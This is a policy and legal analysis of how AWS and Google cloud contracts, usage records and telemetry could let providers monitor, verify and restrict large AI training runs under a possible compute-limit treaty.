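# Cloud terms of service as a legal basis for monitoring customer AI workloads

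## What does a cloud customer agree to, and what would a treaty need to know?

Cloud terms of service are the standard contracts under which companies rent out computing capacity over the internet. These cloud providers range from general providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure to specialised firms that rent out little besides AI chips. A customer accepts the contract by clicking a box or starting to use the service. Among other things, the contract determines what the provider may look at while a customer runs something on its machines, what it may record, whom it may tell, and when it may cut the customer off.

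The clauses matter for AI because many developers do not own the machines they train on. Training, the long computation that turns data into a model, uses tens of thousands of specialised chips at once for the most capable models. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) reported in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had entered partnerships with large American providers. They also raised the possibility that governments might require cloud providers to monitor large-scale use. A new law could impose that requirement, but it is less clear how much monitoring existing contracts already permit, and whether an international agreement on AI could rely on them.

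### Four ways to rent

A customer can rent a whole physical server, known as bare metal. The provider supplies the building, power, cooling and network, and puts no software of its own between the hardware and the customer's operating system. It knows which machines the customer rents and since when, how much electricity they draw, how much traffic enters and leaves, and whether a part has failed. To read the customer's files, it would have to take deliberate extra steps, such as removing a disk or tampering with the server's firmware.

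Many customers rent virtual machines instead. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but runs on the provider's hypervisor, a program that allocates the physical machine's processors, memory and AI chips. The provider normally sees roughly what it sees with bare metal, plus more detailed measurements of how busy each virtual machine is. But because the hypervisor runs beneath the customer's operating system, whoever controls it could in principle copy the virtual machine's memory unless the design prevents this. Confidential computing addresses this risk by using hardware to keep data unreadable to the machine's operator during processing.

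With a managed training service, the customer hands over more of the work to the provider. The customer tells the provider's software where to find the code and data, and how many chips of which type to use. The software then starts the machines, replaces the ones that fail, saves intermediate copies of the model and collects the logs. The provider's systems then hold an orderly description of the job, even if no employee reads it.

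A customer may also rent no machine and only send requests to a finished model that the provider runs. The provider can see the most in this case, because its systems have to process every request in readable form. But there is usually no training to see unless the customer pays for fine-tuning, a short further round of training on the customer's own examples.

Companies that train very large models tend to bring their own training software and rent bare or virtual machines. Providers therefore see less of these training runs than of other workloads, although these are the runs an outside authority would most want them to monitor. Heim and colleagues described the information data-centre operators have about customers' computing as minimal, consisting of the number and types of chips, the times of use, and the amount of internet traffic through the cluster.

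### The documents and their rank

A cloud provider's contract with a customer permits its staff to do less than its equipment makes possible. The contract consists of several documents. A customer agreement contains the general promises, and service terms add rules for particular products. An acceptable-use policy (AUP) lists what customers may not do. A data processing addendum limits how the provider may handle a customer's data, mainly to satisfy privacy law. Some customers, mostly large ones, sign a negotiated agreement that replaces or amends the published terms.

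Because these documents can conflict, providers rank them, though not always in the same order. The AWS Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, takes priority over the AUP and AWS's other policies, but the service terms prevail over the agreement (AWS, 2026). The Google Cloud Terms of Service, last modified on 13 October 2025, rank the data processing addendum first and the service-specific terms last, alongside the AUP (Google, 2025).

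| Rank | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service terms | Data processing addendum |
| 2 | Customer agreement | Order form |
| 3 | AUP, privacy notice, website terms, trademark guidelines | Main agreement |
| 4 | | AUP, service-specific terms, service levels, support guidelines |

The AWS agreement does not list a data processing addendum among its policies, so only the addendum's own text or the service terms can set its rank within the agreement.

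The order of precedence affects what monitoring the terms allow. In its main agreement, AWS promises every customer to leave their content alone, with narrow exceptions. The service terms for a single product could weaken that promise, but the AUP could not. Google reserves a right in its main agreement to investigate suspected breaches of the AUP, which may extend to reviewing customer data, but it also limits all access to that data to what the addendum allows. If the right to investigate conflicted with the addendum, the addendum would prevail. The order only settles conflicts, so where the higher-ranking documents are silent, a clause in the AUP binds the customer as fully as any other.

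The published terms are also easy to change. AWS can amend its agreement and policies by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately, and customers accept it by continuing to use the service. Australian consumers and small businesses get 30 days' notice of changes that hurt them. Material changes to Google's cloud platform terms take effect after 30 days, but changes required by law apply immediately. Google may not update the addendum to widen its processing of customers' personal data unless the law requires the change or the addendum itself permits it. A provider could therefore introduce a new monitoring clause quickly for everyone on published terms, and most quickly if a statute required it.

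Customers with negotiated agreements are harder to reach this way. Google says its online terms do not apply to a customer who has signed an offline version for the same services. AWS rejects any terms a customer adds to a purchase order, so a customer who wants different terms has to negotiate a separate contract. The developers of the largest models are the most likely to have negotiated their own agreements.

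### Three kinds of data

Suppose a start-up rents 2,000 chips for six weeks, uploads its training code and a large body of text, and downloads the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The provider holds three kinds of information about the start-up and makes different promises about each.

The code, the text and the weights are customer content. AWS defines "Your Content" as whatever the customer or its users transfer for processing, storage or hosting, and the computational results they derive from it. Weights fit well as computational results. Google's corresponding term, "Customer Data", covers what the customer provides through the service and what it derives from that data by using the service. Google also has a category called "Customer Applications" for programs that a customer creates or hosts on the platform. A training program is arguably both, which could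 matter because the promise to respect the addendum covers Customer Data but does not mention Customer Applications.

The start-up's name, email address, phone number and billing details are account information, which AWS defines as information about the customer that the customer provides in opening or running the account. AWS excludes account information from Your Content and promises to use it only as the AWS privacy notice allows. AWS separately promises not to disclose Your Content to governments or third parties unless legally compelled, but that promise does not cover account information.

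The provider's own meters also produce usage data, such as a record that 2,000 chips of a certain type were switched on in a certain place for a thousand hours each, with so much network traffic and so much power. Both companies collect some of this data, since they bill by it, and Google stipulates that its own measurement tools determine how much a customer has used. But neither company's main agreement defines usage data. The start-up did not transfer a log of chip-hours to AWS, compute it there, or provide it when opening the account, although an invoice might count as "billing information". The closest fit in Google's agreement is the general clause on confidential information, which protects what one party *discloses* to the other, and it is doubtful whether a customer discloses a figure that Google measured.

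These two agreements make a specific promise about the customer's content but not about usage data. That omission does not amount to permission, because privacy law or another contract document may still restrict what the provider does with usage records.

### What a verifier would want to learn

No treaty limiting AI training is in force. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans would stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but there was no public account of how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments had agreed in September on a channel for major AI incidents and had set their next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to create at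 most a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, not comprehensive governance.

A treaty might prohibit anyone from starting a training run above a certain size without permission. Its verifier, the national authority or international body that checks whether states comply, would need to find out six things about a customer.

A treaty would first need to know who the customer is, and the published terms require little identifying information. To open an AWS account, a customer needs a valid email address and a valid form of payment. The customer also warrants that neither it nor anyone who owns or controls it is on a sanctions list, but this is only the customer's own statement. The party behind a training run may also be an "End User" working under somebody else's account. AWS holds the account owner responsible for End Users and has no contract with them unless it makes one separately.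 Heim and colleagues would limit identity checks to direct buyers of large amounts of AI computing, which spares ordinary customers but can miss a developer who gets computing through one of those buyers.

Place means both the customer's country and the country where the chips are. Governments already care about the combination. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A provider knows where the chips are at least as well as the customer does. AWS lets customers choose the region that stores their content and agrees not to move it out of that region unless the law requires it.

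The bill shows the number and type of chips. A verifier would also want to know how the chips are connected, because thousands of chips without fast links between them are of little use for training one large model. Duration is harder to establish, because a developer can stop a training run, save the model's state, and resume a month later with another company. Each provider would then have an accurate record of only part of the run.

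The total computation is the number most proposals for a limit would turn on, and no meter shows it directly. It is the product of four quantities:

C = N × P × u × t

The number of operations a job performs depends on the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the running time, and the share of that peak the job achieves. The provider knows the first three. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 100 days. At full efficiency they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). A job that achieves 40 per cent of the peak performs 6.9 × 10²⁵, and one that achieves 60 per cent performs just over 10²⁶, which was the reporting threshold in the US executive order of October 2023 that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The same invoice could therefore cover a run above or below the threshold.

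Invoices are much more useful for ruling customers out. A customer who has used fewer than about 28 million hours of such chips cannot have reached 10²⁶ operations on them, however efficient its code, and nearly all customers are below that level. However, a customer could split a run between providers. Google forbids customers to spread one application over several accounts to avoid fees, but using two providers breaks no such rule, so someone would have to add up the records from both. This is another reason to establish customers' identities, since without them no one could tell which records to add together.

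Purpose is the hardest of the six. Heim and colleagues noted that computers serving a finished model to the public need constant internet traffic, while training mostly reads data stored nearby. A provider may therefore be able to guess whether a customer is training a model or serving one, but not what the model is for. Purpose sometimes matters more than the amount of computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the threshold above. A verifier could ask the customer to declare its purpose, but checking the declaration would probably require inspecting the customer's code or data.

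Most of the items on the list are usage data, which the provider can read or estimate from its own meters. The exceptions are identity and the customer's home country, which come from account information, and purpose, which would have to be found in customer content. This is encouraging for a verifier because the two agreements make the fewest promises to the customer about usage data.

### Inspecting, recording, disclosing, suspending

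A provider that has a record may not be free to hand it over. "Monitoring" covers at least four powers that a provider may or may not have over its customer. It may *inspect* (open customer content), *record* (make and keep logs of what the customer does), *disclose* (tell somebody else what it knows), and *suspend* (stop the customer's use of the machines). A verifier that needed to know only chip-hours would need the provider to record and disclose. Checking a declared purpose would also require inspection, and stopping a forbidden run would require suspension, perhaps without inspection.

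The contracts attach different conditions to each of these powers. Google may review customer data when it investigates a possible breach of its acceptable use policy (AUP), but it may disclose a customer's confidential information to an outside authority only as far as legal process requires. Its power to record is even narrower for customers of its generative AI services. If automated tools flag possible abuse, Google may log the customer's prompts, but only to decide whether a violation has occurred. It may suspend a customer who leaves an AUP violation uncorrected for 24 hours, and in some other cases it may suspend a customer immediately.

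AWS's terms distinguish more sharply between inspecting or disclosing a customer's content and cutting off service. The main agreement contains no general right to look through content for breaches of the AUP, and AWS may disclose content to a government only where the law or a binding order makes it necessary. But AWS may suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. It may also terminate the agreement immediately to comply with the "requests of governmental entities". A government could therefore ask AWS to drop a customer without issuing an order, and the contract would let AWS agree, but the same request would not entitle AWS to show the government any of the customer's code.

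## When may a provider look inside a customer's training job?

AWS and Google both reserve a right to investigate customers who may have broken their rules, but not a general right to look through rented machines to see what is running on them. A provider's reason for looking therefore determines what it may open.

AWS spreads its rules on inspecting customers' training jobs over three documents: the customer agreement, the service terms (AWS, 2026), last updated on 11 May 2026, and the acceptable use policy (AWS, 2021), last updated on 1 July 2021. Google keeps most of its rules in its main terms.

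| Clause | Trigger | Scope | Notice to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS customer agreement, 1.4 | Access is necessary to maintain or provide the services, or to obey the law or a binding order | Customer content | Only of the legal requirement or order, unless the law forbids notice |
| AWS AUP | AWS suspects a violation of the AUP | Not stated for the investigation; AWS may remove or disable content and resources | None stated |
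| AWS service terms, 1.3 | AWS makes a reasonable request in order to verify compliance with the agreement | Information and materials related to the content, which the customer supplies | The request itself |
| Google terms, 3.1 | Potential violation of the AUP by the customer | Customer Applications, Customer Data and Projects | None stated |
| Google terms, 5.2 | A purpose that the data processing addendum allows | Customer Data | None stated |

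Either company could thus investigate a customer internally without telling them. AWS promises to tell customers when a court order requires it to access their content, but not when it accesses the content because it considers this necessary to run the service.

Google has revised its terms several times since October 2025, apparently without changing these clauses. Google Cloud's change log lists no amendment to section 3.1 between September 2022 and June 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to online contracts, compared the September 2026 revision with the previous text and found changes only to billing, suspension and termination. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, Google extended its existing usage restrictions in October 2026 to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own.

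This wording does not apply to specialised clouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, which each write their own terms. A right that AWS or Google has over its customers is not evidence that these companies have the same right.

### What AWS may open

Some uses of the AWS exception for maintaining and providing the services are easy to accept. If a virtual machine is flooding the network and slowing down other customers, AWS may need to look at what is causing the traffic. If a disk is failing, AWS has to copy what is on it.

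The difficult case is a suspected breach of the AUP that harms nobody else on AWS's systems, such as a fraudulent website run by a customer who pays the bill on time. The AUP permits AWS to investigate any suspected violation but doesn't specify how. Whether AWS may open the customer's files depends on whether enforcing the AUP counts as "providing" the service.

AWS's right to investigate violations of its acceptable use policy (AUP) arguably allows it to look inside a customer's training job. The customer accepted that right because the agreement incorporates the AUP. AWS may also remove content that violates the policy, and it is hard to identify the right file without knowing what is in it. A provider that never enforced its rules would soon host enough fraud and malware to make the service worse for everyone.

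But the wording of the agreement favours the opposite view. Access has to be *necessary*, and AWS can investigate a good deal without opening content, by reviewing complaints, checking its own network records or asking the customer. Elsewhere, the customer consents to AWS using content "to provide the Services to you and any End Users". That describes work done for the customer, and policing the customer does not easily fit that description. The promise not to access content also takes precedence over the AUP.

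AWS's agreement doesn't define "providing", but Microsoft's data protection addendum of January 2024 defined it to include troubleshooting (which covers preventing and detecting problems) and keeping products secure. Even that definition fits technical faults and attacks better than breaches of policy.

The narrower reading therefore seems right. AWS may open content when a job threatens its systems or when the law compels it, but suspicion of an AUP violation isn't enough by itself. On machines that use its Nitro hardware, AWS may be unable to open content at all, since it promises that its staff have no means of reaching the content there.

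American courts may never rule authoritatively on when a provider may look inside a customer's training job. AWS and its American customers must settle most disputes by binding arbitration, and courts have little power to review the result. European customers contract with a Luxembourg company and can sue in the courts there, so a public ruling is more likely to come from Europe.

The AWS service terms exclude resource identifiers, metadata tags, access rules and similar management information from Your Content, though these can reveal a good deal about a job. If a developer labels 5,000 machines "pretraining-large-v3", the promise in section 1.4 does not stop AWS from reading the label. AWS recommends that customers put nothing confidential in such labels.

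AWS also has a much clearer right to inspect hardware than to inspect what runs on it. A customer can have AWS equipment, called Outposts, installed in its own building. The customer must then give AWS staff prompt and reasonable access to inspect the equipment, and may not require them to sign anything before entering. Nobody else may open or move the equipment, except in emergencies or with AWS's written permission, and the customer acknowledges that it may contain tamper monitoring. A verifier that wanted to count chips in a private building would ask for much the same powers. Outposts customers grant AWS these powers by ordinary contract, though their consent is easier to get because AWS owns the machines.

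### What the customer must hand over

Section 1.3 of the AWS service terms also requires customers to provide "information or other materials related to Your Content" when AWS reasonably requests them to verify compliance with the agreement. AWS does not need to suspect a violation first. The clause also avoids the argument about what "providing" means, because the customer chooses what to send and AWS does not access the content on its machines.

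Sinnet, the Chinese company that operates AWS's Beijing region, imposes the same duty in the same words. Any agreement between the United States and China would therefore start with a clause of this type already in force in both countries.

How much AWS could demand is less certain. The materials can include software, since the clause mentions copies of "client-side applications", which are programs that run on a user's own device and connect to the service. But materials "related to" the content may mean documents about the content rather than the content itself. A request for a complete set of model weights, worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, would also be hard to defend as reasonable when a less intrusive question would be enough.

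For a limit on the size of training runs, less intrusive questions might well do. A common approximation for language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text is

C ≈ 6 × M × D

where C is the total number of operations, M the number of parameters in the model, and D the number of tokens (word fragments) it is trained on. Suppose a customer declares a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below a limit of 10²⁶.

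The provider can compare this declaration with its own billing records. If the customer used 25 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chips could have performed at most 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the declared run would have used 40 per cent of that, which is an ordinary level of efficiency. If the customer used 60 million chip-hours, the declared run would account for only 17 per cent of the maximum. The customer may have had many failures, run experiments on the side, or served a finished model from the same machines. It may also have trained something larger than it declared. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but the provider can use it to identify which customers to question further, without opening any files.

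Two further clauses strengthen this method. The service terms require customers to make sure that whatever they tell AWS through its website, including in requests for higher usage limits, is accurate, complete and not misleading. A developer that wants thousands of chips will normally have to make such a request. If AWS then asked what the chips were for, a false answer would itself breach the contract. AWS also requires anyone who publishes a benchmark of its services to give it all the information needed to replicate the test. A developer that advertised how fast it could train on AWS's chips might therefore owe AWS a fairly detailed description of its training setup.

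Developers would have good reason to be cautious about answering AWS's compliance questions. An answer emailed to a compliance team probably does not count as "Your Content", and the confidentiality clause in the customer agreement protects only AWS's information. Unless the parties have a separate non-disclosure agreement, the parameter count a customer discloses for an unreleased model might have less protection than the model itself, stored on AWS's disks.

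The customer's duty to provide information is also limited to what AWS requests to verify compliance with the agreement. If the agreement doesn't restrict the size of a training run, asking about the size doesn't help verify compliance, and the customer could reasonably decline to answer.

Google's main terms impose no equivalent duty on customers to answer questions about their own use. They do require customers to try to prevent unauthorised use of their accounts and to notify Google of any that occurs. Google has less need of a duty to answer questions because it reserves a power that AWS does not.

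### What Google may open

Section 3.1 of Google's terms lets Google review Customer Data, Customer Applications or Projects (the units in which a customer groups its machines, storage and settings). But section 5.2 prohibits any access to Customer Data that the data processing addendum does not allow. The two sections can be reconciled in two ways.

On the broad reading, section 3.1 permits Google to review Customer Data, and the addendum regulates how Google handles what it sees. Recent versions of the addendum support this reading because in them the customer instructs Google to process data in order to provide, secure and monitor the services. Checking for abuse could well be a form of monitoring. Google revised section 5.2 in February 2023, but its change log shows no revision of 3.1 then or in the next three years. If Google had thought that the new 5.2 took away its power to review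 data, it would probably have deleted that power from 3.1. It is also hard to see why 3.1 would mention Customer Data if it did not permit Google to review it.

The narrow reading starts from the flat prohibition in section 5.2. On this reading, section 3.1 lists steps an investigation "may include" without removing other limits on them. Google would then need a purpose from the addendum every time it opened a customer's data. Monitoring "the services" might only mean watching Google's own systems for faults and attacks, not reading the files of a customer who isn't disrupting anyone. The addendum's higher rank supports this reading.

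Only a court could settle the matter. A public ruling is possible because Google Cloud's terms send disputes with most customers to the state and federal courts of Santa Clara County, California. The broad reading looks somewhat stronger, because a narrower one has difficulty accounting for a clause that expressly names Customer Data.

Even on the narrow reading, a training job is only partly protected. Because section 5.2 does not mention Customer Applications, Google could argue that training code counts as an application and that it may therefore inspect the code. The addendum would still protect the training text and the weights. The code might be more useful to a verifier, since it normally specifies the size of the model and the amount of data.

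Both readings require a potential violation of the AUP. "Potential" is a lower standard than AWS's "suspected", and Google might meet it with little evidence, but the AUP must still contain a rule that the customer could be breaking.

### Does a large training run break any rule?

The AWS AUP contains six prohibitions. Customers may not use the services:

- for illegal or fraudulent activity;
- to violate the rights of others;
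- to threaten or promote violence, terrorism or other serious harm;
- for anything that encourages the sexual abuse or exploitation of children;
- to break into, tamper with or disrupt other people's computers, software and networks;
- to send spam.

The general part of Google Cloud's AUP has nine prohibitions, which cover much of the same conduct. It adds bans on interfering with Google's services, on probing them for vulnerabilities, and on using them to break the terms of other Google products. It also applies expressly to AI agents. Neither policy mentions model training, model size or the amount of computing a customer uses.

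A large training run could still violate one of these rules because of how the developer carries it out. If the developer copied books without permission, it may have violated the rights of others, and a publisher's complaint would give either company a reason to investigate. But the investigation would concern where the text came from, and a small model trained on the same books would be just as suspect. If a model in training can use the internet and breaks into somebody else's server, the customer has breached the security rule, regardless of the run's size.

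The ban on promoting serious harm is a weaker basis for inspection. Training an extremely capable model might endanger the public, but creating a risk isn't the same as threatening or encouraging harm. A provider that treated such training as a violation would also have to apply that reading to its largest customers. AWS's separate Responsible AI Policy applies to customers who use AWS's own AI services, so it does not seem to cover a developer that rents plain machines and brings its own training software.

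Under the present acceptable use policies, the size of a training run does not give AWS or Google grounds to investigate it. But both policies prohibit illegal activity without listing specific laws, so if a country banned unlicensed training above 10²⁶ FLOP, those runs would violate both policies as soon as the ban took effect, without any change to the wording. AWS could then ask the customer for its licence, and Google could review the Project.

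A treaty alone would probably not have this effect. Treaties bind states, so a developer breaks no law by exceeding a limit that its country has agreed to but not yet enacted. The policies also don't specify which country's law applies, and a developer in one country might rent chips in another where the same run is lawful.

With such a statute in force, the difference between "potential" and "suspected" violations would start to matter. Suppose an unlicensed customer has used 40 million chip-hours on the chips from the earlier example. The run would exceed 10²⁶ operations only if the chips ran at nearly 70 per cent of their peak, which is higher than usual for large runs. Google could start a review on the grounds that a violation is possible, but AWS would find it harder to say that it suspects one.

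### What the mining bans show

A provider could write a rule about training into its contract without a new law. AWS, Google and Microsoft already have rules restricting cryptocurrency mining, in which computers make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle in return for digital coins. Mining is legal in the United States and many other countries, but AWS forbids customers to use its services for it, with no exceptions. Google forbids it without prior written approval, and Microsoft adopted a rule like Google's in December 2022.

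These clauses establish the principle that a provider can restrict a whole class of workload because of what the computation is, even if the customer harms nobody and pays in full. Google's clause, like the treaty limit described earlier, forbids the activity unless someone has approved it. A provider could reuse that wording, replacing "cryptocurrency mining" with "training runs above 10²⁶ operations".

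The comparison with cryptocurrency mining has limits. Providers have their own reasons to dislike miners, who often use stolen card details or hijacked accounts and leave someone else with the bill, whereas developers of large models are among the best customers a provider can have. The mining rule is also simpler to apply because it has no threshold, so finding mining software is enough to establish a breach. A provider that finds training software still has to work out how much computation the job will use in total, perhaps across several companies.

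A provider's right to inspect customer data also depends on where the contract places the rule. Google's mining rule is among the general restrictions in section 3.3 of the main terms, and the AUP does not mention mining. But section 3.1 lets Google review customer data only for potential violations of the AUP. Read literally, the contract lets Google forbid mining and suspend the service for it, but gives Google no express right to check the customer's data for it. AWS's mining ban is in its service terms, so its right to investigate under the AUP does not cover mining either. The customer's duty to supply information does cover mining, because that duty applies to the whole agreement.

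A provider adding a rule on large training runs would face the same choice about where to put it. Google would have to put it in its acceptable use policy to gain an express right of review. AWS would do better to put it in its service terms, which take precedence over the customer agreement, and rely on the customer's duty to answer questions. In either case, the rule would apply only to customers on published terms.

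### How Google scans memory for miners

Google reads the memory of some customers' virtual machines to find cryptocurrency miners, through a security product that the customer activates. Google introduced the product, Virtual Machine Threat Detection, in February 2022. It works from the hypervisor, so it needs no software inside the virtual machine, and an intruder who has taken over the machine can't switch it off from there.

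The tool periodically scans a running machine's memory and compares the contents with hashes of known mining programs. A hash is a short code that matches only if the same piece of program is present. The tool also uses pattern rules to detect features that many miners share, such as the fixed numbers in the puzzle calculation. These rules can catch a modified program that no longer matches any hash. When the tool finds a match, it reports the machine and the suspicious process in the customer's security console, and the customer decides what to do.

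At first, customers had to switch the tool on. Since its general release in July 2022, it has been on by default for organisations that newly activate the premium edition of Google's Security Command Center, though they can turn it off. A customer who never activates Security Command Center does not get these scans.

This gives the scanning a much firmer contractual basis than section 3.1 could. The customer has ordered the service and Google reads the memory to provide it, so there is no dispute over whether enforcement counts as providing the service. A provider could do the same for training runs by making a scan a condition of renting more than a certain number of chips. The customer would then consent to inspection when placing the order.

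The scan itself would be harder to adapt to detect hidden training runs. Customers who activate miner detection want it to work, because they pay for whatever an intruder runs. But a developer hiding a training run controls the code being scanned and could disguise it. The developer could also rent bare metal, where there is no hypervisor to scan from, or a confidential virtual machine, whose encrypted memory Google's tool cannot read.

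A scan of even an honest developer's machine would give an ambiguous result. Developers write their own training programs but build them on a few widely used software libraries, which a scan could recognise. They also use these libraries to run small experiments and serve finished models to the public, so a match would show only that the machine was doing some kind of AI work. The provider could already have guessed that from the type of chip the customer rented.

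## What can a provider record and infer without opening customer content?

A provider knows a lot about its customers without opening their files, because it has to bill them, plan capacity and replace broken machines. It can use the bills to rule out a very large training run by most customers, but showing that one took place is harder, especially if the customer is trying to hide it.

### What providers promise about usage data

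The main AWS agreement does not define usage data, but the service terms define one category, "Individualized Usage Data," as data about a customer's use of the services that is specifically identified with the customer's account. AWS promises not to use this data to compete with the customer's products. That promise matters to AI developers because Amazon sells its own models and could infer from a rival's chip rentals when the rival's next model is due.

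This clause does not require AWS to keep the data secret, delete it or refrain from analysing it. In the next clause, AWS reserves the right to use information about how customers use its services to improve those services. Sinnet makes the same promise and reserves the same right in AWS's Beijing region.

The better reading is that AWS may analyse usage data to work out what a customer is running, for any purpose except competing with that customer, subject to privacy law and any negotiated agreement. A customer could argue that AWS, by reserving the right to use the data to improve its services, gave up every other use. But AWS would then have had no need to promise not to compete, since that use would already be ruled out. A company also doesn't normally need permission to read its own electricity meter. Even on the customer's reading, AWS could classify workloads to run its data centres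 more efficiently, though it would struggle to describe a check on treaty compliance as a service improvement.

AWS also shares some usage data with other companies. When a customer uses another company's model through Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives access to finished models, AWS may tell that company about the use but may not include customer content. With Claude Platform on AWS, which provides access to Anthropic's models, AWS and Anthropic may share usage information with each other. These clauses show that AWS does not treat all usage data as secret, but they don't apply to rented chips, and giving records to a government raises separate legal questions.

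Google's privacy notice for its cloud products covers Service Data, a category limited to personal information, so a company's total chip-hours would probably fall outside the notice. Under Microsoft's data protection addendum of January 2024, customers authorised Microsoft to compile statistics for purposes such as billing and capacity planning, provided it did not analyse the content of their data. The purposes did not include checking compliance with a treaty.

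### From records to workloads

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed account of what cloud providers could do with such records, argues that providers should have legal duties in four roles. As *securers*, they would protect models and data from theft. As *record keepers*, they would collect and preserve information about how much computing each customer used. As *verifiers*, they would check whether a customer's activity matches what the customer has declared. As *enforcers*, they would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

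Providers already do much of the record keeping that verification requires. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, large and small providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect detailed measurements from their machines and use them to understand customers' workloads. The new step would be processing these records to draw a conclusion about a particular customer.

The records differ in how much they reveal and how easily a customer can distort them:

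| Record | What a provider can learn from it | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | The kind of workload and its rough size | Yes, but the job becomes less efficient |
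| Activity of each chip and its memory | The same, with more precision | Yes, but the job becomes less efficient |
| Code, data, training settings | What exactly the customer is training | Depends on the method of checking |

The first four rows contain the data providers need for *workload classification* and for what Heim and colleagues call *compute accounting*, an estimate of how much computation a customer has used. Providers do not normally collect the customer content in the last row.

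In one proposed procedure, the provider first lists the hardware configurations on which a customer could efficiently train one of the most capable models. The list could be short because providers tend to specialise in a few types of chip. The provider then collects measurements from known workloads on those configurations and works out what distinguishes one kind of workload from another. When a customer rents such a configuration, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the machines are for. It compares the answer with an automated classification of the workload, and investigates further if the two disagree or the classification is uncertain.

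In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run to have other recognizable features besides light internet traffic. It would occupy tens of thousands of chips and keep them busy at a fairly constant level. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns that reflect how the developer divided the model among them. A model serving the public tends to have a more variable load because people send more requests at some hours than at others.

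Checking more specific facts, such as which text the developer used or whether it ran a required safety test, requires *detailed workload verification*. Heim and colleagues considered this impossible without access to code or data, unless confidential computing could prove those facts without revealing anything else. A provider can therefore use classification to help enforce a rule about the size of training runs, but not a rule about the data used in them.

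Ansari (2026) reached similar conclusions about what is ready for use in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. He rated billing records as deployable now and workload classification as deployable where customers cooperate. He judged that power monitoring was good enough to find large clusters, but that a provider would need other signals to distinguish AI training from other workloads, such as a climate simulation.

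### Did the customer cross the limit?

Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days, which the provider bills as 72 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. The most the customer could have computed is

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the job's utilisation, the share of peak performance it achieves, is 40 per cent, the customer has performed about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations and exceeded a limit of 10²⁶. At 38 per cent, it has performed 9.8 × 10²⁵ and complied. The bill does not show whether utilisation was above or below the threshold of just under 39 per cent.

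Idle time and divided workloads can change the answer. If machines sat idle awaiting repair for 4 million of the 72 million chip-hours, a job that achieved 40 per cent the rest of the time would also total 9.8 × 10²⁵. The customer may also have divided the chips among several jobs, in which case the total is only an upper bound for each. Traffic records help distinguish these jobs, since machines that exchange no data are probably not training the same model.

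The peak speed is also uncertain. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, which implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, the customer with 72 million chip-hours would need 61 per cent utilisation to reach the limit, which is unusually high. But many recent chips perform roughly twice as many operations per second if the developer uses less precise numbers, so the provider needs to know the number format as well as the type of chip.

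The standard "GPU utilisation" reading is little help in measuring how much of a chip's capacity a customer is using, because it gives only the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. A chip can show 100 per cent on this measure while achieving 40 per cent of its peak performance. More detailed performance counters record the operations themselves, and Ansari notes that H100 chips already have them. But Heim and colleagues described measuring an individual customer this closely as unusual, and thought a provider would have to explain it clearly in its terms of service.

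The provider can also estimate utilisation from power draw. Power does not rise in proportion to useful work, so the provider would have to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip. In this example, if it estimated utilisation at 40 per cent, give or take five percentage points, the total could be between 9.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.17 × 10²⁶. To conclude that the customer had crossed the limit, the provider would have to know utilisation to within about one and a half percentage points.

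Most customers aren't this close to the limit. The provider can use the bill to rule out anyone below about 28 million hours on the faster chips, and a single job that used more than 139 million hours would have crossed the limit even at 20 per cent utilisation. The provider needs better measurements, or answers from the customer, only when usage falls between those figures. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. Treaty negotiators could also write the limit in chip-hours, with a conversion rate for each type of chip. That would penalise developers with inefficient code, but the provider could apply the limit using its billing records.

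### How reliably can a provider recognise training?

A customer that used 72 million chip-hours might not have been training a model. Many of the early results on workload classification came from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers built on it reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues doubted that these results would carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. A 5 per cent error rate may also be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

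Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether telemetry can show if a chip is training a model or doing something else. They read nine standard measurements from each chip once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. These measurements contain no code, data or model weights, and reading them does not noticeably slow the job. The dataset covered 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, including cryptocurrency mining and video rendering as well as AI.

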